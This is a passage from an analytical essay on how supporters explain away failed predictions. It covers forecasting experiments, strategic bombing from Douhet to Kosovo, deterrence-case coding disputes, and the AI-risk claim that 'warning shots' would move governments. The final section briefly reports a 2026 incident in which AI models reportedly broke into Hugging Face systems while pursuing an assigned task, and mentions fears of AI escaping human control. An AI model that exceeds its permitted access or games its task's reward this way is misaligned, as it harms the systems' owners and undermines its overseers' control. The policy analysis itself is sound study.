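Cochrane's evidence is weak too. He chose Friedman and Ronald Reagan as examples after history had, in his view, proved them right, and he did not count the hedgehogs who were equally sure of principles that failed. Gardner and Tetlock found another defence of hedgehogs more plausible, that their bold forecasts account for many of the rare successes in predicting surprises. Hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the successes justify them is a value judgment.

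It remains possible that hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts, since neither side had direct evidence on the question. But conditional forecasts are the easiest to excuse when they fail, so even a real advantage would be hard to see in hedgehogs' records.

### Inventing explanations in the laboratory

Non-experts also explain away failed predictions. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, repeated and extended an unpublished study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a psychologist's sketch of a student called Tom W., which described him as orderly, self-centred and lacking sympathy for others, and were told that it was based on tests of uncertain validity. They guessed what Tom went on to study, learned that he was training to teach handicapped children,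 and then wrote an explanation.

Only 8 per cent of the participants gave the obvious explanation, that the sketch was wrong. Another 75 per cent added something new, for instance that Tom had struggled while growing up and wanted to help children. The researchers classed these additions as auxiliary hypotheses. In a second story, about social relations, 47 per cent added an auxiliary hypothesis, and in a third, about the physical world, 35 per cent did. The average for the 119 participants across the three stories was 52 per cent.

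In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports with clues about each source's credibility. In one pair, an anonymous blog accused a politician of corruption and a respected news outlet then refuted the accusation. Participants could have dismissed the less credible report, but they invented auxiliary hypotheses in 27 per cent of cases. The figure was highest, at 38 per cent, when a less credible report came first and a more credible one contradicted it, though the analysis found no statistically reliable effect of credibility.

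Tom may really have had a difficult childhood, so these percentages do not measure how often people are wrong to explain something away. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, the samples were small, and researchers had to sort free-text answers into categories. The experiments do show that people readily invent an additional fact even when it would be easier to doubt what they first read. Someone defending their own policy has a stronger motive to do the same.

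### Overconfident officials

People who are too sure of their predictions are more tempted to explain away failures, because more of their predictions fail than they expected. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, measured this overconfidence among people who work on national security. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at one of four colleges for advanced military education. They made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023.

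For each of 30 to 40 statements, officials estimated the chance that it was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

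Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything earns 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent did worse than 0.25. Friedman still credits them with some knowledge, since they could tell which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

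The officials were especially likely to believe false statements. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. If this tendency carries over to claims such as "the embargo will end the programme", officials will approve too many strategies and later have many failures to explain.

The survey measured quick intuitions, but real decisions get more thought, and there is some evidence that this matters. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman replies that first impressions anchor later analysis and that leaders often act on intuition anyway. He cites the George W. Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. His study did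 not ask officials to explain their errors, so it shows why they might need excuses but not how often they make them.

### Why institutions rarely keep score

A government could discourage bad excuses by recording forecasts and checking them, but the people who would have to agree to this often have reasons to refuse. Gardner and Tetlock describe the problem from the point of view of a famous commentator invited by academics to a forecasting contest. A bad result would damage the commentator's reputation, and even a fairly good one would disappoint, because simple statistical rules are hard to beat and the audience expects brilliance. It is safer to sound insightful and avoid forecasts that can be checked. Less famous experts within organisations face the same risk, since a contest might show that they forecast no better than their assistants.

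Audiences do little to change this. According to LeCompte's account of the book, most people who read forecasts lack the time or resources to check them, so they judge them by signs such as fame, a prestigious employer or a detailed story. Forecasters with these traits may be less accurate. Tetlock found that the experts who appeared most in the media tended to be more overconfident, and that the media preferred decisive hedgehogs to cautious foxes.

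American intelligence agencies have similar worries. Friedman notes that they have traditionally resisted proposals to collect systematic data on the accuracy of their judgments, on the grounds that the data could expose analysts to excessive criticism. The worry is reasonable, because analysts who are punished for every wrong forecast will write forecasts too vague to be wrong. Some scholars think fear of professional criticism already makes analysts too cautious, which would fit the Canadian findings.

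A ministry that runs an embargo also has reasons to prefer certain explanations for why it failed. Saying that the strategy was never really tried lets the ministry argue for more ships and customs officers, and saying that the result is late may leave the final judgment to another minister. The ministry usually holds the enforcement records, so outsiders who doubt either explanation need the ministry's help to check it. Officials can still sincerely believe an explanation that suits their department.

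Some feedback would be easy to provide. Friedman gave a random group of officials a short note, which took about two minutes to read, on how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged a Brier score of 0.274, clearly better than the 0.291 of officials who did not see the note, but they would still have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. In every group he taught, participants told him that they had never come across this kind of feedback, or even the idea that someone could collect it.

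## Strategic bombing and deterrence: two theories that outlived failed predictions

Strategic bombing means attacking an enemy's cities, industry or government instead of its forces on the battlefield. Its early advocates claimed that it could defeat a country almost by itself. Wars have repeatedly tested this theory, the best known in air forces, in public, so air forces have had more feedback than most institutions. Deterrence, or preventing an action by threatening consequences that outweigh its benefits, has also met many apparent failures. Supporters kept both theories but protected them in different ways.

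### What the bombing theorists predicted

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet imagined a single bombing unit dropping about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on the centre of a large city. He thought life there would stop by the next day. If the attackers did the same to ten, twenty or fifty cities, he expected people to flee to the countryside and then "rise up and demand an end to the war" before their army and navy had time to mobilise. He believed that no real defence was possible and that anti-aircraft guns were a waste of resources.

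In Britain, Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, also expected bombing to work mainly by frightening people. He claimed that its effect on morale outweighed its physical effect by twenty to one. Venable, in *#BookReview*, thinks he seems to have made up this ratio. *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* describes a staff conference in July 1923 at which Trenchard said that the nation able to stand being bombed longest would win a bombing duel between Britain and France, and that the French would probably give way first. The following March, his staff considered attacking the enemy's airfields before its cities, but rejected the idea even though they admitted that military history seemed to recommend it. In 1928 Trenchard told the other service chiefs that an air force could defeat a nation without first defeating its armed forces.

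Officers at the US Air Corps Tactical School expected bombing to work by damaging the enemy's economy. According to an essay in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, an Italian collection on war and civilians, the school's principles called for precise attacks on selected industrial targets and did not aim to break civilian morale. General Henry Arnold, who led the American air forces during the Second World War, wrote in 1941 that the most economical way to bring a big city to its knees was to destroy its power stations. The school's instructors also believed that bombers in close formation could fight off enemy fighters without an escort.

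All three shared a core claim: bombing an industrial country's cities or industry will make its government give in before anyone has beaten its army. The mechanism was panic for Douhet and Trenchard and economic collapse for the Americans. To get a prediction from this claim, they also had to assume that:

1. Bombers can get past the defences.
2. Crews can find and hit their targets.
3. The air force has enough bombers.
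4. The chosen targets matter to the enemy.
5. Politicians will let the campaign run its course.

Over the next sixty years, supporters of bombing blamed every one of these.

### Germany and Japan

The RAF had evidence before the Second World War that bomber crews struggled to find and hit their targets. In 1917 a naval air officer, Lord Tiverton, reported that five squadrons could easily set out for one target and only one reach it, while the other four bombed villages, believing they had succeeded. In a 1937 trial, crews spent a week bombing 30 parked aircraft inside a circle 1,000 yards across. They destroyed or wrecked 13, damaged 6 and missed 11. *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* criticises the Air Staff less for the crews' poor aim than for its unwarranted confidence that no serious problem existed.

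In August 1941 a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, reported on more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken during night raids that summer. Among crews who said they had attacked their target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the industrial Ruhr it was about one in ten. After the Butt Report, accuracy was the obvious assumption to blame, and the RAF tried to improve it. It gave crews radio navigation aids, and specialist units began to mark targets for other crews. In February 1942 the Air Ministry also told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. In practice this meant bombing whole towns, which crews could find more easily than factories.

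In December 1943 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, told the Air Ministry that his Lancaster bombers could, by 1 April 1944, reduce Germany to a state in which surrender was inevitable. His force was much larger and more accurate than the one Butt had studied. But on the night of 30 March German defences brought down 95 of the 795 bombers that set out for Nuremberg. Germany fought on for another thirteen months, until enemy armies had overrun most of the country.

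The British also had evidence from their own cities, where German raids killed more than 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941 without causing an uprising to demand peace. Trenchard, by then retired, nevertheless wrote in May 1941 that Germans were unusually susceptible to bombing, much as he had said of the French in 1923. If foreigners always have weaker nerves than the British, the endurance of Londoners is not evidence of how Berliners will respond to bombing.

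Douhet's English translator defended the theory more directly in his footnotes. In one, he wrote that the social collapse Douhet described was exactly what seemed to have happened when Germany bombed Poland, Holland, Belgium, France, Greece and Yugoslavia. German armies had also invaded all of those countries, so their defeats could not show what bombing does alone. The translator's list does not include Britain, which Germany had bombed but not invaded. In another note, he conceded that anti-aircraft guns had become immeasurably more effective since 1921, but said this did not alter the essential validity of Douhet's argument.

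American daylight raids showed that bomber formations could not protect themselves. On 14 October 1943 German defences destroyed 60 of the 291 bombers that set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. Commanders blamed the lack of an escort, and from early 1944 they sent fighters with extra fuel tanks all the way to the target. They expected these fighters to wear down the German fighter force, which happened within months, so the change counts as a repair in Lakatos's sense.

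The choice of targets also changed. After the war, the staff of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study, found that attacks on ball bearings had no measurable effect on essential war production. German arms output had roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 while the raids grew heavier. Civilians lost faith in victory but kept working. Attacks on fuel did far more damage. Allied bombers turned to Germany's synthetic oil plants in May 1944, and their monthly output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. The Survey's staff judged air power decisive in western Europe. They also thought attacks on electricity, never an Allied priority, would have done serious harm.

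More recent historians agree that bombing hurt Germany's war effort in the last year of the war. *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) cites Adam Tooze's finding that attacks on the German economy and transport after September 1944 had devastating and immediate effects. It also cites Phillips O'Brien's argument that bombing made it harder for the German army to manoeuvre.

This success came through a different mechanism than the theorists had described. Fuel shortages grounded aircraft and stranded tanks, which helped Allied armies win, but they did not make Hitler's government give in. The original theory claimed that bombing could defeat a country before its army lost. Anyone who cites 1944 as proof of that theory has replaced its claim with a different one, that bombing helps defeat the army.

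Japan is the hardest case for critics of strategic bombing. It surrendered in August 1945 before any invasion of its main islands, after American bombers had burned most of its large cities and dropped two atomic bombs. But a naval blockade had also cut off most of its imports, and the Soviet Union had just attacked its army in Manchuria. The surrender fits the bombing theory, but it also fits explanations in which bombing mattered less.

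### Vietnam, Iraq and Kosovo

From March 1965 to November 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers expected gradually rising pressure to persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South, but Hanoi sent far more troops there.

Many airmen blamed political limits for the failure of the bombing campaign against North Vietnam. Johnson and his advisers chose many of the targets, kept bombers away from much of Hanoi and Haiphong, and paused the campaign several times. This explanation was partly tested in the summer of 1966, when Johnson permitted attacks on North Vietnam's oil depots, as his military chiefs had long urged. Aircraft destroyed most of the large depots within weeks, but the North had dispersed its supplies, and intelligence agencies saw no sign that its army was short of fuel. A panel of scientists advising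 the Pentagon concluded that summer that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war.

Supporters of bombing prefer to cite December 1972, when B-52s attacked Hanoi and Haiphong over eleven days and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement the next month. They argue that Johnson would have won if he had done this in 1965. But Johnson had wanted Hanoi to give up the war in the South, whereas the 1973 agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay there while the Americans went home. Hanoi's acceptance of these much better terms does not show that it would have accepted Johnson's. Venable and Lukasik add that the 1972 raids largely hit military targets, which makes them weak evidence for attacking civilians.

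In 1990 Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force planned a campaign against Iraq that he called Instant Thunder, to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder. He thought that six to nine days of precise attacks on Iraq's leaders, communications and electricity could drive Iraq out of Kuwait without a ground war. Commanders put much of his target list into a larger plan. After more than five weeks of bombing, which also fell heavily on Iraqi troops, the coalition still launched a ground offensive, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Defenders of Warden's idea could point out that commanders restricted attacks on Baghdad after bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a shelter there on 13 February. But by then the campaign had lasted almost four weeks, several times as long as Warden had predicted.

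NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999 to stop its forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. On the first night the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she expected success in a relatively short time. The campaign lasted 78 days, and the expulsions accelerated after it began. Critics within the air forces blamed the cautious initial choice of targets. They have some support, because Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, moved towards a settlement only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Venable and Lukasik think the shift convinced him that NATO was willing to destroy the country's infrastructure, though they also credit diplomatic and economic pressure.

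### Pape and his critics

The political scientist Robert Pape tested the theory against most of this history in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He sorted air campaigns by the way in which they are supposed to change an enemy's mind:

- **Punishment** hurts civilians so that they press their government to stop.
- **Risk** increases the harm in steps, so that the enemy gives in to avoid worse.
- **Decapitation** attacks leaders and their communications.
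- **Denial** attacks the enemy's forces and their supplies, so that it cannot reach its military goals.

Pape concluded that only denial works, and that bombing far from the battlefield is rarely the best way to achieve it. In his view, coercion succeeds only if the enemy gives in long before complete military defeat. He counted the bombing of Germany as a failure because Allied troops had to fight their way across the country. He attributed Japan's surrender mainly to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which had made the defence of the home islands hopeless.

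Pape's critics made objections of very different strength. Warden replied in 1997 that Pape undervalued attacks on leaders and concentrated too much on armies, although many conflicts are about more than territory. Barry Watts thought that Pape's picture of war was too linear and left out chance and friction. That may be true, but if war is too unpredictable for Pape to show that bombing cities fails, it is also too unpredictable for Warden to promise results in nine days. *Bombing to Win*, a critique from the US Air Force's Air University, criticizes Pape's book for giving decision-makers no structure for designing a campaign, which is an objection to its usefulness rather than its accuracy.

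Venable and Lukasik make a better point when they argue that Pape's categories overlap. Military leaders are part of the armed forces, so an attack on them could count as either decapitation or denial. The 1944 attacks on German oil and railways hit targets far from the battlefield, which advocates call strategic, but they worked by weakening the army, which is denial. Supporters and critics of strategic bombing can therefore both cite those attacks as evidence. Venable and Lukasik also argue that denial achieves little when an enemy hides or disperses its troops, as Serbia did.

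Kosovo matters most because it happened after Pape had published his theory. He would have expected strikes on Serbian forces to do more than strikes on Serbia itself, but the reverse seems to have happened. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued from this case that Pape gave strategic bombing too little credit for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. Pape's defenders can reply that Milosevic had lost Russian support and feared an invasion, but they need the same kind of evidence that they demand from the air force, such as records of what Milosevic feared before he settled. NATO's 1995 campaign in Bosnia fits Pape's theory better, because strikes on Bosnian Serb artillery and troops, together with ground forces, brought the Bosnian Serbs to negotiate.

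### Which changes were repairs

The table applies Lakatos's test to the main explanations for failure.

| Campaign | What failed | What supporters blamed | Did the change lead to a new prediction that held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British night raids on Germany | City raids did not force a surrender | Poor accuracy, then too few bombers | Accuracy improved, but no surrender followed |
| American day raids on Germany | Formations could not defend themselves, and ball-bearing raids barely slowed production | No escorts, and the wrong targets | Yes: escorts wore down the German fighters, and oil raids cut off fuel |
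| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Hanoi did not stop supporting the war | Political limits | Not clearly: the 1973 agreement came after heavier raids, but demanded much less |
| Iraq, 1991 | Attacks on leaders did not make a ground war unnecessary | Limits on attacks in Baghdad | No: nobody showed that fewer limits would have brought the regime down |
| Kosovo, 1999 | A short campaign did not stop the expulsions | Cautious choice of targets | Partly: Milosevic settled after heavier strikes, but under other pressures too |

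Precision weapons are the strongest candidate for a repair to the theory of strategic bombing. From 1965 American pilots attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times without bringing it down. In May 1972 a small force with laser-guided bombs knocked down part of it. Advocates of guided bombs had predicted that these weapons would hit targets that ordinary bombs missed, and they have been right many times since. Guided bombs also changed what air forces bought and how they operated.

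Guided bombs repaired only the assumption about accuracy. They did not show that an enemy will give in once the bombs hit, but they made that claim easier to test, because a failed campaign could no longer be blamed as easily on missed targets. Suppose an airman gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and thinks that, with unguided bombs, there is a 0.3 chance that all the supporting assumptions hold. By Strevens's formula, a failed campaign should lower his confidence only to 0.62. If guided bombs then raise the 0.3 to 0.8, another failure should lower it to 0.25.

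Many airmen eventually changed their minds. Venable and Lukasik, who teach at the US Air Force's staff college, report that arguments that bombing alone can win wars have lost force since the 1970s, and that most airmen now want to support armies and navies. But the change took about fifty years from the publication of Douhet's book, and the Second World War was not enough to complete it.

### Which crises count as tests of deterrence

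Historians can usually agree on when a bombing campaign began and when the enemy gave in. But when deterrence works, no attack occurs, so observers must infer that someone wanted to attack and that a threat changed their mind.

Rational deterrence theory holds that a state is less likely to attack the more it expects the defender to fight back and the more harm it expects from a war. General deterrence keeps rivals from seriously considering an attack, while immediate deterrence is a threat made once an attack looks possible. Extended deterrence uses threats to protect a third country.

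Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected crises of extended immediate deterrence from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to find out what makes threats succeed. They counted 58 crises, of which 34 (59 per cent) were successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same crises and accepted only ten as deterrence cases, at most two of them successful. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that the two sides agreed on what deterrence and success mean. They disagreed about which events fitted the definitions.

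For Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, a crisis counted only if historical evidence showed that the challenger seriously intended to attack and that the defender seriously intended to fight. Huth and Russett looked at behaviour, such as threatening statements and troop movements. They counted a failure if the challenger's attack killed more than about 200 people or if it won major concessions under the threat of force. These rules led to quite different readings of the same events:

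- In 1946 the Soviet Union put pressure on Turkey. Lebow and Stein saw no sign of a planned attack. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, relied on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements, and argued that only Soviet behaviour mattered for coding the threat.
- In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Two other scholars, Alexander George and Richard Smoke, called this a failure of American deterrence, and Huth and Russett called it a success. Both can be right, since the Americans failed to prevent a blockade but no attack followed.
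- In 1964–65 the United States threatened North Vietnam. Lebow and Stein classed this as compellence, an attempt to make someone stop what they are already doing. Huth and Russett thought that it was deterrence as well.
- In May 1967 Egypt tried to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Lebow and Stein counted a success, though a brief one, and Huth and Russett counted a failure because Israel attacked Syria in June.

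Lebow and Stein's rule tends to remove successes, because an attack shows that the challenger meant to attack, while a state that backs down can always say it was never serious. If Huth and Russett had dropped half of their 34 successes for lack of proof about the challenger's intentions and kept all 24 failures, their success rate would have fallen from 59 to 41 per cent without any change in the historical record.

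The rule still makes sense, because a threat cannot deter an attack that nobody intended. Huth and Russett objected mainly to Lebow and Stein's procedure. They wanted explicit rules for judging intentions independently of the known outcomes, and said that Lebow and Stein had not provided any. But Huth and Russett made similar judgments themselves. They deleted some cases when new evidence showed that the supposed attacker had never meant to attack, and they dropped Italy's 1935 invasion of Ethiopia because Britain had made only one verbal threat.

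Their results also depended on the list of cases. Their statistical model classified 78 per cent of outcomes correctly in 1984 and 84 per cent in 1988, but they had revised the cases between the two studies. Guessing "success" for each of the 58 crises would have been right 59 per cent of the time, so the model did capture some pattern in the cases.

Later scholars have reworked the same material with different results. *Practicing Coercion*, which treats deterrence theory's claims as statements about necessary and sufficient conditions, finds stronger support for them in Lebow and Stein's data than in the data of the theory's defenders. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new list of crises from 1895 to 1985 and adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure. That would help classify crises such as Munich in 1938, where Britain and France gave Hitler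 part of Czechoslovakia and war did not follow at once.

### Achen and Snidal's defence

Before most of this exchange, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989) defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, arguing that critics had tested it with procedures so biased as to be useless. They used the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held close to the Chinese coast, to show how inconsistently scholars classified cases. Russett treated it as a success for deterrence, George and Smoke treated it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think it acute enough.

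Their central objection was to using crises as evidence. A crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed, so a study of crises alone leaves out the threats that worked earlier. Suppose 100 rulers are tempted to attack. Threats dissuade 90 of them before any crisis begins and 2 more during the crises that follow. The historical record then contains 10 crises and 2 successes, about what Lebow and Stein found, although threats worked 92 times in 100.

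Suppose instead that only ten rulers were ever tempted, and that threats dissuaded two of them. The record would look the same, but deterrence would have failed 80 per cent of the time. Achen and Snidal were right that a low success rate in crises does not refute the theory, but its supporters cannot count the missing 90 as successes either.

Achen and Snidal also applied an argument very like Duhem's to the critics' sources, which were often leaders' statements about their own motives. They argued that such evidence tests two claims together, that the theory is correct and that the leaders' reports are accurate, so it bears on the theory only if one can trust the reports. Huth and Russett made a related complaint, suggesting that Lebow and Stein confused the theory's auxiliary assumptions with its core.

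Achen and Snidal admitted that nobody had written down a fully satisfactory version of rational deterrence theory, and compared accepting it to believing Newton's laws before physicists understand gravity. They added that it remained the only intellectually powerful theory available. By Lakatos's standard that is a reason for scholars to keep it, but a government about to rely on a threat also needs to know how often threats work.

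Defenders of deterrence did point to evidence that could go against them. Some researchers compared pairs of states over time, including pairs that stayed at peace, and asked whether alliances or a strong balance of power were associated with fewer wars. Such studies probably understate the effect of deterrence, because many pairs have no quarrel. If sharing a superpower ally seems to lower the chance of war by 10 per cent across all pairs, and half the pairs never had hostile intentions, the true effect on the rest is 20 per cent. Defenders who make this argument must also accept a finding that alliances make no difference as evidence against deterrence.

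### Fearon's repair

James Fearon offered a more ambitious answer. He accepted that threats in crises often fail, and argued that a better version of the theory should have predicted it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down pay a price at home, so they do not threaten lightly.
2. If a challenger expects the defender to fight, it will begin a crisis only if it badly wants what is at stake.
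3. The defender knows this and sees little point in bluffing, so its counterthreat is usually credible.
4. The challenger has already accepted the risk of war, so the credible counterthreat often fails.

By contrast, a challenger that expects no resistance may start a crisis in the hope of an easy gain and give up when it meets even a doubtful threat. Fearon compares two German decisions. In July 1914 the German chancellor privately thought it about as likely as not that Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Russia's mobilisation was credible but did not stop the war. In 1903 German diplomats pressing Venezuela to pay its debts expected no resistance from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, though historians still dispute whether he would have gone to war.

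Fearon's version of deterrence theory is theoretically progressive in Lakatos's terms because it makes an unexpected prediction. Within a set of crises, credible threats should fail more often than doubtful ones, and deterrence should fail more often when there are signs that the defender would fight, such as an alliance. The older theory predicts the opposite. Fearon thinks that Lebow and Stein unknowingly confirmed his version, since they kept only crises with credible threats and found few successes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their rule about intentions would have removed many successes even if Fearon were wrong.

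Fearon offered a better test in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), where he applied a model of crisis bargaining to data that Huth and Russett had collected for another purpose. By Zahar's standard, their cases can count as new evidence, provided that Fearon did not build the model to fit them. But his version partly protects the older theory from falsification, because the claim that credible threats prevent attacks now applies mainly to general deterrence, where success leaves no crisis to count.

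### Blaming execution and redefining the test

Supporters of bombing mostly blamed execution, while deterrence theorists mostly argued about what counts as a test. They differed because of what observers can see. Everyone knew that Bomber Command had attacked Germany and that Germany had not surrendered by April 1944, so Harris's defenders had to say that the attack was inadequate. Nobody can see an attack that a threat prevented, so scholars had to decide which cases without an attack were successes before they could calculate how often deterrence worked.

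An air force that blames its aim for a failed bombing campaign has to spend money on better weapons, and the next war then shows whether they produce the promised result. A scholar can drop a crisis from a list of deterrence cases without building anything, and no later event need show that this was a mistake. This difference explains why the dispute about bombing narrowed over time, while the dispute about deterrence cases could go on with the same crises. Recoding cases is not dishonest for that reason, and Fearon's work shows that an argument about cases can lead to a better theory.

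Defenders of both theories have used both methods. Supporters of bombing redefined the test when they counted Germany's defeat on the ground as a victory for air power. Officials and commentators often defend deterrence by blaming its execution, a habit that Duck of Minerva's *Deterrence can never fail, it can only be failed* (2023) criticizes. Its target is an article in which Liam Collins and Frank Sobchak argue that Washington was too timid to deter Russia from invading Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

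The post accepts that deterrence failed and that American leaders made mistakes, but argues that failure alone does not show a harder line would have worked. For example, some critics blamed President Barack Obama for cancelling a missile defence system in Poland and the Czech Republic. The system that replaced it was easier to upgrade into the kind Moscow feared, so it is hard to call the change a surrender. People who blame NATO's expansion draw the opposite conclusion from the same wars, and they too need evidence of what Russia would have done under a different policy.

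## The claim that AI warning shots and demonstrations would move governments

Some AI researchers fear that a future system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many of them doubt that arguments alone will make governments restrict AI, but expect governments to act after a "warning shot", an accident that makes the danger obvious. This theory is newer than air forces' theory of bombing and has had very few tests, while air forces had decades of wars in which to test theirs.

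In the general form of a strategic theory, Y is state action that greatly reduces the danger, C is the period before AI systems become too powerful to control, and M is alarm among officials and the public. X is harder to define, because nobody in this debate proposes to cause a disaster. It usually means preparing to use an incident, or staging a harmless display of what AI systems can do. For some people X is waiting, which is also a strategy if it leads them to put off other work.

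### A strong version and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim is that an alarming AI incident would lead governments to act decisively. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive. NDTV also reported Russell as saying that only such a disaster would jolt world leaders into acting. That is a different claim, since leaders might need a shock and still respond badly to it. Anyone who plans around an incident is relying on the first claim, that the incident would be enough.

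The weak form of the claim is only that an incident makes strong action more likely. Several people defended versions of it after *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) attacked the strong form. Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, posted it on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave governments perhaps a 10 per cent chance of behaving sensibly about advanced AI, especially with warning shots. Another commenter gave a 20 per cent chance of some government action against the risk of extinction and a 5 to 10 per cent chance of action that made a real difference, which he thought was still enough to plan around.

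Evidence affects the two versions very differently. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance of taking strong action in an ordinary year, and a believer in the strong version thinks an incident raises this to 90 per cent. If an incident happens and the government takes no strong action, the odds on the strong version, against the view that incidents make no difference, should fall about tenfold.

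Someone who holds the weak version might think an incident raises the chance of a strong response from 2 to 10 per cent. Inaction is likely either way, so one disappointment lowers the odds on the weak version by only 8 per cent, and ten in a row lower them by a little more than half. A single strong response would multiply the odds by five. The weak version may well be true, but its holders can honestly keep believing it through a long run of failures.

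### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" in two ways. Some define it by its cause, as a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing something its developers or users do not want) that falls short of catastrophe. Others define it by its effect, as any event that makes many officials and researchers much more worried about catastrophe. The second definition could include a very persuasive book but would exclude a deadly accident that changed nobody's mind.

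If an event counts as a warning shot only when it alarms people, then "warning shots alarm people" is true by definition, like the earlier claim that effective embargoes work. Stricter definitions assume more of the theory. One proposal counts an event as a convincing warning shot only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development, which leaves little to test. When an incident prompts no response, people who use such a definition can say it was not a real warning shot.

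Defining a warning shot by its cause makes the claim testable, but people then have to agree on the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many news outlets said the models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that such language confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task the models had been told to do, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A definition by cause also leaves out misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with an AI system, though misuse might alarm governments more than any misalignment.

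### Six links

For an incident to produce the result its advocates want, six things have to happen:

1. An event occurs that is serious but not catastrophic.
2. Officials and the public notice it.
3. They put it down to the danger in question, and not to a careless company or a hostile state.
4. Officials believe that the danger is real and will grow.
5. Someone has a usable policy ready.
6. Governments adopt it in time and in a strong enough form.

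If each of these six links has a 0.8 chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each link would need a chance of about 0.89. The strong version, at 90 per cent overall, would need about 0.98 at every link. Early links can hold without the later ones. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes "a policy and regulatory whirlwind" after the incidents of 2026, which shows that governments noticed them.

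Multiplying the links can also make the chance of success look too low. Once an event has happened, the chance of getting through the remaining five links is 0.33, at 0.8 for each link. Suppose, though, that half of all possible events are unmistakable, with a 0.95 chance at each remaining link, and the other half are murky, with 0.65. The average at each link is still 0.8, but the chance of getting through all five rises to 0.44, because the unmistakable events do well at every stage. There may also be more than one event. If three events each had an independent 0.33 chance, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. They are unlikely to be independent, though, since a government that had no policy ready after one accident may have none after the next.

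In comments on Soares's post, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each wrote out their own chain. Both were quick guesses about whether a warning shot would prevent disaster, not just whether a law would pass.

| Step | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Under 10% | 75% |
| People respond well to it | 80% | 17.5% (a 50% chance of a good plan and a 35% chance of enough influence to carry it out) |
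| The response prevents disaster | 70% | 5% |
| All of these | Under 5.6% | 0.66% |

Most of the disagreement is not visible in the totals. Larsen's figures imply a 56 per cent chance of success once a warning shot has happened, and Lifland's imply less than 1 per cent. Part of the gap arises because they were estimating different things. Larsen had researchers and companies in mind, and thought them easier to move than governments. Lifland counted only cases in which the warning shot made the difference between disaster and a good future. He also accepted as warning shots events that misrepresented the main danger, as long as they frightened people. This looser standard makes a warning shot more likely, but it also makes it easier for people to draw the wrong lesson.

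Even a prompt and forceful response can be counterproductive. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, pointed out that physicists convinced Western governments that atomic weapons were possible before anyone had built one, and that the governments responded by building them as fast as they could. A government that sees how powerful AI has become might likewise try to get ahead of its rivals.

### What political scientists know about focusing events

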